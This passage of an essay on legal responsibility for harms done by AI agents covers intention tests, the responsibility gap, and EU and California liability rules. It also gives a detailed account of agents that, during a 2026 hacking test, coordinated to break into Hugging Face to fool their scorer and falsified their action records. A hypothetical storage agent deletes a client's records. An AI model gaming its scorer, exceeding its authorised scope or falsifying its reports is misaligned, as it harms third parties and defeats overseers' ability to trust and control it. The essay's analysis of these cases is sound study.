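In a simulated example, a car hit a pedestrian on a crossing. A parked truck had hidden the pedestrian, and a puddle had made the road slippery. Cano Córdoba counted a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intention and one of at most 0.25 as evidence against it, if agency was at least 0.5. Examiners could set stricter thresholds for criminal cases than for civil ones. In the original scene, a driver built to hit the pedestrian if it got the chance had a quotient of 0.73, but agency was only 0.18,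 so there was no verdict. The method then varied the scene, for instance by removing the truck or making the road less slippery, and averaged the results, giving more weight to moments when agency was high.

| Driver | Scenes examined | Intention quotient | Agency | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built to hit the pedestrian if it could | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intention |
| Ignored the pedestrian | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Not enough evidence |
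| Cautious | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence against intention |

The verdicts match how the drivers were built, but the drivers were simple programs made for the demonstration, not trained neural networks. The method also needs an accurate model of the environment and of how the agent acts in it. Such a model is already hard to build for a street, and probably harder for an agent that can write any command.

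A more basic limitation is that the method doesn't identify beliefs. Cano Córdoba imagines a car whose camera misreads speed limits of 30 as 80. The car would appear to be speeding on purpose in slow zones, even though it was trying to obey the signs. Cano Córdoba argues that other road users face the same danger whether the car speeds on purpose or by mistake. That danger may be enough reason to take the car off the road, but blame depends on whether the speeding was deliberate.

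The same problem would arise in the storage case. If the deletion is treated as a single decision, an agent trying to protect the client's records might lose them in 1% of reruns and one trying to destroy them in 99%, while the actual agent loses them in 90%. Agency is then 0.98, and the quotient is 0.89/0.98, or about 0.91. An agent that consistently mistook another folder for a backup would get the same score, so the high score does not establish that the agent intended the loss.

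Varying the circumstances helps show why the agent lost the records. Suppose it loses them in only 2% of reruns when given a note that there is no backup, so the quotient falls to 0.01. This drop suggests that the agent originally did not know there was no backup. An indifferent agent's quotient would have stayed high despite the note, and a score-seeking agent's would have fallen when the company switched off the check.

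Averaging can hide this pattern. The average of the original case and one case with the note is 0.46, which is inconclusive. With three such cases instead of one, the average falls to 0.23, which counts as evidence against intention. The verdict changes with the examiner's choice of cases, even though the agent is the same. When assessing blame, the examiner would do better to report each case separately. The examiner would still need evidence of what the agent had registered in the original run.

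## Holding people and companies responsible when the system's state is unknown

The client's records are gone, whatever the storage agent had registered, and the client may want compensation. It can't sue the agent, because the law treats AI systems as property, and Idaho and Utah have passed statutes against granting them legal personhood. It has to turn to the people and companies behind the agent, who may all reply that they didn't want the deletion and couldn't have predicted it.

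In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that this reply can be a good one. On the traditional view, people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it. But a machine that learns keeps changing after it leaves its makers, and its behaviour depends partly on experiences they didn't choose. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) quotes Matthias's claim that whoever makes or runs such a machine is "in principle not capable of predicting the future machine behaviour". If the machine isn't a responsible agent either, the result is what Matthias called a responsibility gap, in which we can't fairly hold anyone responsible for the harm.

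How well the argument fits language models depends on what counts as prediction. The weights normally stay fixed during a task, so a supplier can run the same agent on thousands of practice jobs and measure how often it deletes something it shouldn't. Like an insurer estimating house fires, the supplier can then predict how often losses will happen, but not which client will lose which folder. The measured rate may still be wrong, since real jobs involve text, stored notes and other agents that the practice jobs lacked, and an update may change the weights.

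### Replies to Matthias

A common reply is that people can be responsible for taking a risk even if they couldn't predict the result. A company that lets an unpredictable agent delete files usually knows that it is unpredictable, and can ask which precautions the danger justifies. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested a formula for this. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

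where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that one job in 2,000 destroys an only copy, with an average loss of $100,000. The expected loss is $50 a job. If the company could have kept all deleted files for a month at a cost of $20 a job, it was careless not to.

The company can do this calculation without knowing why the agent deletes the only copies of files, because keeping the files works whatever the reason. The value of other precautions does depend on the reason. Giving the agent a list of backups would help only if it didn't know which files were backed up. If that ignorance accounts for 30% of the losses, the list would save $15 a job, so it wouldn't be worth $20 a job. The company may therefore need to know how often each explanation is true to choose its safeguards, even if nobody ever finds out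 which one was true of this deletion.

But taking a risk is usually a lesser wrong than causing harm on purpose. A clerk who destroyed a client's only records for a bonus would deserve severe blame, while a company whose carelessness let an AI system do the same may deserve much less. This leaves a gap in responsibility only if the rest of the clerk's share of blame has to fall on somebody, and there may be no such blame to assign. When a careless owner lets a vicious dog out, we blame the owner for carelessness and don't look for anyone else to blame for the viciousness.

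A different reply is that a company can be at fault for choosing an opaque system. We blame a drunk driver who cannot brake in time for deciding to drink before driving. Likewise, a company that could have used a simple script with readable rules can hardly excuse itself by saying that nobody understands its agent. This reply is weaker where every system that can do the job is opaque, as with much of the work people now give to language models. The company would then be at fault only if it was wrong to use any such system, or if it gave the system more power than the job required, such as permission to delete files permanently.

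People can also accept responsibility in advance. In 2015 Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that someone of high enough rank could agree to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon does, before anyone deploys it. Someone would then always have to explain what happened and accept the penalty. However, agreeing to take the blame doesn't make a person blameworthy, just as a parent who pays for a broken window isn't the one who broke it. Prior acceptance is a good way to decide who takes the penalty, but it leaves Matthias's question about moral responsibility largely unanswered.

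### Treating an AI system's conduct as intentional

Some legal rules require intent, and one way to apply them to AI is to loosen what intent means. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay argue that the law has never treated intent simply as a fact about someone's mind. In a 1954 Virginia case, a man named Zehmer signed an agreement to sell his farm and later claimed it was a joke. The court enforced the agreement because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed a serious offer. American statutes recognise contracts that software concludes without human review, with the intent supplied by the decision to deploy the software for that purpose. Courts also convict corporations of crimes, although corporations have no minds.

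Gervais and Nay therefore want courts to ask when they should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a specific legal purpose. The system would gain no rights, and the court would attribute the system's conduct to a person or company. In the storage case, a court could treat the agent's report of success as the company's own statement to the client if the client had reasonably relied on it. The court could do this even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that the agent's words mean nothing.

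This seems convincing for contracts, because contract law protects people who rely on what others appear to mean. Criminal law is a harder case because, although juries infer intent from conduct, a defendant can rebut the inference with evidence of what they actually believed. If a court simply treats a system's conduct as intentional, it is unclear what would count as a rebuttal, and anyone sent to prison would be a human who may have had no such intent. For criminal law, Gervais and Nay themselves favour a targeted use of recklessness and endangerment offences, which depend on how people deployed the system.

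Mukherjee and Chang propose a framework that relies more on evidence about the system. They compare AI to slaves in Roman law, who could do business with a fund their master gave them to manage. The master was fully liable for deals he had ordered, and otherwise only up to the value of the fund. Courts could therefore decide what the master owed without treating the slave as a legal person.

For AI, Mukherjee and Chang would have courts examine three observable features: how the system pursues goals (in place of intent), how it makes predictions (in place of foresight), and its safety design (in place of the standard of care). The court would then graph how the people, companies and AI systems involved influenced one another. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent launches several others that copy huge amounts of protected material. The user gave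 a lawful instruction and couldn't supervise what followed, and the developer can say that it sells a general-purpose tool. The graph is meant to show whose choices made the copying likely.

The features used as substitutes for intent and foresight would not help much in the storage case. The agent was pursuing a goal under all three explanations, and its general ability to predict consequences is weak evidence of what it registered before one deletion. Its safety design is more informative, because anyone with access to the software can find out whether the agent had to check for backups before deleting a folder and, if it didn't, who decided that.

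### Judging the people by an objective standard

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin propose holding the people who design, deploy and use AI to objective standards, which avoid the question of what the system intended. They argue that current AI agents don't have intentions in the way humans do, so rules that require intent could end up protecting everyone who uses these agents from liability. Under objective standards, a court might presume that people intended the foreseeable consequences of their actions, require reasonable care, or impose liability without fault.

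Ayres and Balkin use defamation as an example. In the United States, a public figure who sues for libel has to prove "actual malice", meaning the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Nobody can prove this of a language model that falsely accuses someone of a crime. But the rule exists to stop lawsuits from frightening people out of discussing public affairs, and a program can't be frightened. They think a defective product is a better comparison, where the question is what each company in the chain of production could have done to prevent the harm, such as filtering the output.

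Gervais and Nay cite this view as an example of "metaphysical denial", the claim that AI systems can't have intentions because they have no minds. Their criticism applies more to the reasoning behind the proposal than to the proposal itself. Even if the storage agent did intend to destroy the records, a court could still ask whether the company had taken reasonable care, and in both accounts the defendant is a person or a company. The accounts differ most when intent is essential to a rule, as with spoofing in financial markets. A duty of care could require a trading firm to test its program for patterns that look like spoofing, but it wouldn't determine which cancelled orders were spoofing.

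An objective standard still requires evidence of what people knew, but not of the system's inner state. The court has to know what the developer had learned from its tests and which warnings it had received, and emails often record both.

### Product liability in Europe

Under strict liability, a person or company can be liable for harm even if they were careful. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) imposes this liability on manufacturers for damage from defective products, including software. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the rules apply to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. The previous directive, from 1985, still covers older products.

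A claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Proving a defect in a neural network could be extremely difficult, and Article 10 makes an exception for such cases. *The new EU Product Liability Directive*, by the law firm Shoosmiths, explains that if technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes the defect or the causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption. DataGuidance, a legal information service, adds that claimants don't need to explain an AI system's specific characteristics to benefit from the presumption. They have to argue that proof would be excessively difficult, but they don't have to prove that difficulty.

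The difficulty of finding out how an AI system works can help the claimant in a civil case, whereas doubt about a defendant's state of mind protects the defendant in a criminal trial.

The directive also requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning or acquire new features after its release when they decide whether it is defective. A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product reached the market. But this defence isn't available if the defect comes from a software update under the manufacturer's control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. A company therefore can't rely on Matthias's point that the machine has changed since it was sold if the company made the change.

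Another defence keeps a version of Matthias's argument. Unless a member state has chosen otherwise, a manufacturer isn't liable if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the best knowledge available anywhere, so a company can't use its own ignorance as an excuse. But the defence might succeed if researchers had no way to detect a dangerous tendency in a network.

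The client in the storage case would probably get no compensation under these rules. The directive compensates only natural persons, and it covers destroyed data only if the data weren't for professional use. Someone whose family photographs the agent deleted might have a claim, but a business that lost its accounts would have to rely on contract law or ordinary negligence law.

### California's rule on autonomous AI

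California made a narrower change with *Civil Code § 1714.46*, which began as AB 316 and took effect on 1 January 2026. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill, *AB 316*, presents it alongside the state's older rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care.

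The new section rules out "the agent did it by itself" as a defence. Defendants can still dispute that their conduct caused the harm or that the harm was foreseeable, and they can argue that someone else was partly at fault. So a company can't cite Matthias's gap directly, but it can argue that nobody could have expected what happened. How well that works depends on how broadly courts describe the harm. If an agent deletes a folder because it mistook it for another folder's backup, that particular mistake would be hard to foresee, but a court could ask instead whether it was foreseeable that an agent with permission to delete files might delete the wrong ones, which it easily would be.

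The system's inner state can matter again when several defendants have to divide the compensation they owe. The three explanations in the storage case suggest that different companies are responsible, which will matter to those companies even though the client may not care which of them pays.

### What moved the agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI then let three outside researchers examine the agents' records for a total of six days. Two were from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes in unusual detail what such an examination can establish.

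Each agent in the test had to retrieve a secret string from a program by exploiting a specified weakness. This was impossible for an estimated 30–40% of the programs, though the test's builders hadn't intended that. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

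METR concluded that the agents' main motive was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it, not to steal the answers. They had already found a way to produce the secret strings, but they believed the scorer would read the record of their actions and fail them for getting the strings in the wrong way. OpenAI hadn't switched on any such check, so the strings would have been enough. The agents were therefore both seeking a score and ignorant of how to get it, which shows that the three explanations in the storage case can be combined.

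The agents' written reasoning provides part of the evidence for this motive. METR had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tag every motive it found. It tagged 97 with an interest in the scorer and 89 with an interest in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts, so at least 86 had both tags. When the model had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. METR had no time to check the tags carefully, and notes that the two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent could want other agents' records to learn about the scorer.

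The agents' situation is better evidence than the tags. Agents that could already produce the right strings and were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution had little to gain from stealing answers. This reasoning doesn't depend on an AI model's reading of a transcript, but it assumes that the agents were acting sensibly to get a pass. Some had no clear idea how the attack would help and just hoped to find something useful.

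There is also evidence that the agents knew the attack was off limits. METR checked between 10 and 30 transcripts and found that agents often wrote that they were doing something unintended. One noted that "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", and another decided to continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Among the few that held back, one refused to take part because it considered the attack malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to private data. None of them alerted a human. About 95% of the agents ran on the same model, so a statement about what "the model" intended would hide differences between runs.

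### Doubts about the transcripts

The agents' written reasoning may be incomplete, as with any model. The records of their actions were also unreliable, because some agents had learned to falsify them. In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%, the record listed a command the agent hadn't run or a result the command hadn't produced. All the falsifications METR found were small, obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out more skillful ones, which would be harder to find.

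The agents seemed uninterested in altering their written reasoning, even though a scorer that read it would have detected their plans to cheat. They were trying to fool the scorer, and METR found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to fool people. This makes their reasoning somewhat more credible evidence of their motives.

Other problems had more ordinary causes:

- Most transcripts had gaps, often because an agent's software had restarted. METR estimated that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board.
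- The transcripts didn't give the time of each action. METR had to reconstruct the times, which matter if one wants to know what an agent had read before it acted.
- OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, by which time agents had gained control of the system that held it. METR thought it unlikely that they had changed the messages, but couldn't exclude it.
- OpenAI had first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it found by searching for signs of intrusion. These turned out to contain only about 30% of the relevant activity. METR revised its account substantially once it had the larger set.

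The transcripts were also too long for people to read, many of them millions of tokens long, so METR relied on AI agents to read them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the attackers, and they often adopted the attackers' point of view. One described how an attacker had submitted a malicious change under a harmless title, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR saw no sign that its agents were deliberately lying, but doubted that it would have noticed if they were.

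### A witness that nobody could question

The best way to test the proposed motive would have been to run the agents again and tell them that no check on their records existed. If they had attacked Hugging Face to find out about such a check, this should have stopped most of them. Agents that wanted solutions for some other reason would have carried on.

METR couldn't try this with the model behind 95% of the attackers, an experimental system that OpenAI had never meant to release. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. There may have been good security reasons for this, but it left the investigators with nothing to compare the original runs with. OpenAI didn't say it had destroyed the model, so someone might still be able to question it one day.

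The agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Those questions concern the model's lasting tendencies, which matter more than its motives in one run for deciding whether its developer should have foreseen the attack. Readers criticised these limits on the forum LessWrong, where the report also appeared as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. Some also objected that OpenAI could redact the text, and one called for the kind of access that American investigators have after a plane crash. METR states that OpenAI was forthcoming and twice invited the team back to see more data.

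### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's laws on public nuisance and unfair business practices. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them, according to Boone's (2026) Associated Press report, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

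The agents' goals hardly matter to this case. The complaint dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped the test environment, and that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

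Matthias thought that makers of learning machines might escape responsibility because they can't predict what the machines will do. California's complaint instead treats unpredictability as a reason for OpenAI to have contained its models better, alleging that the company was well aware that they "do not behave predictably". If a company knows it can't predict a system, a court can ask why it connected the system to anything valuable.

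An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singles the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The reply could hurt OpenAI on foreseeability, since the whole industry has identified the danger. But it may also help OpenAI, because if no laboratory yet knows how to prevent such incidents, it is harder to say what reasonable care would have required, other than not running the tests.

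What OpenAI knew, and when, will probably matter more than anything in the agents' activations. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company didn't realise at the time that the attack was happening. That would weaken an accusation that it knowingly let the attack continue, but support one that its monitoring was inadequate. The two sides are already in dispute over the records. The complaint says that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

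### Records that a later finding would need

The July investigation suggests what a company would have to keep if anyone is to find out later what a system had registered and why it acted:

- The exact weights and settings of the model, in a form that someone can still run. A company can lock a dangerous model away, provided that independent examiners can question it under supervision.
- The full text of each run, including instructions, written reasoning, retrieved notes and the results of commands. If the software picked tokens at random, the record must show which ones it picked, or a rerun may take a different path.
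- A snapshot of the agent's surroundings before it started, including its files, permissions, stored memory and the scoring software. Without the scoring software, nobody could have established that the agents were wrong about the check.
- A separate, timed log of the commands that actually ran, stored where the agents can't reach it. Comparing it with the transcripts would have exposed the falsified commands.
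- The records of every agent involved and the messages between them, and not just those that a search for wrongdoing turns up.
- Test results, earlier incidents, alerts and the decisions people made about them, since foreseeability depends on what the company knew or should have known.

Companies wouldn't have to store activations if they kept the text of each run and the old version of a model after an update. Examiners could then recompute the activations they need, apart from small differences in rounding. Storing the activations themselves would take up far too much space. A fairly small model such as Llama-3.1-8B computes 4,096 numbers for each token at each of its 32 layers. At two bytes per number, that is about 262 kilobytes per token, or 1.3 terabytes for a run of five million tokens, compared with about 20 megabytes for the text of the same run.

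The law gives companies mixed reasons to keep these records. Under the European directive, a court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the defendant refuses. But the duty covers only evidence that the defendant has, so a company that never made a record may have nothing to hand over. The records also contain private data and can incriminate the company that keeps them. Companies are therefore likely to keep the fewest voluntary records in the cases where investigators would most need them. Companies may also delete records too soon. The storage company's client might not try to open the missing folder for a year, and a company that keeps its logs for a month would have deleted them by then.
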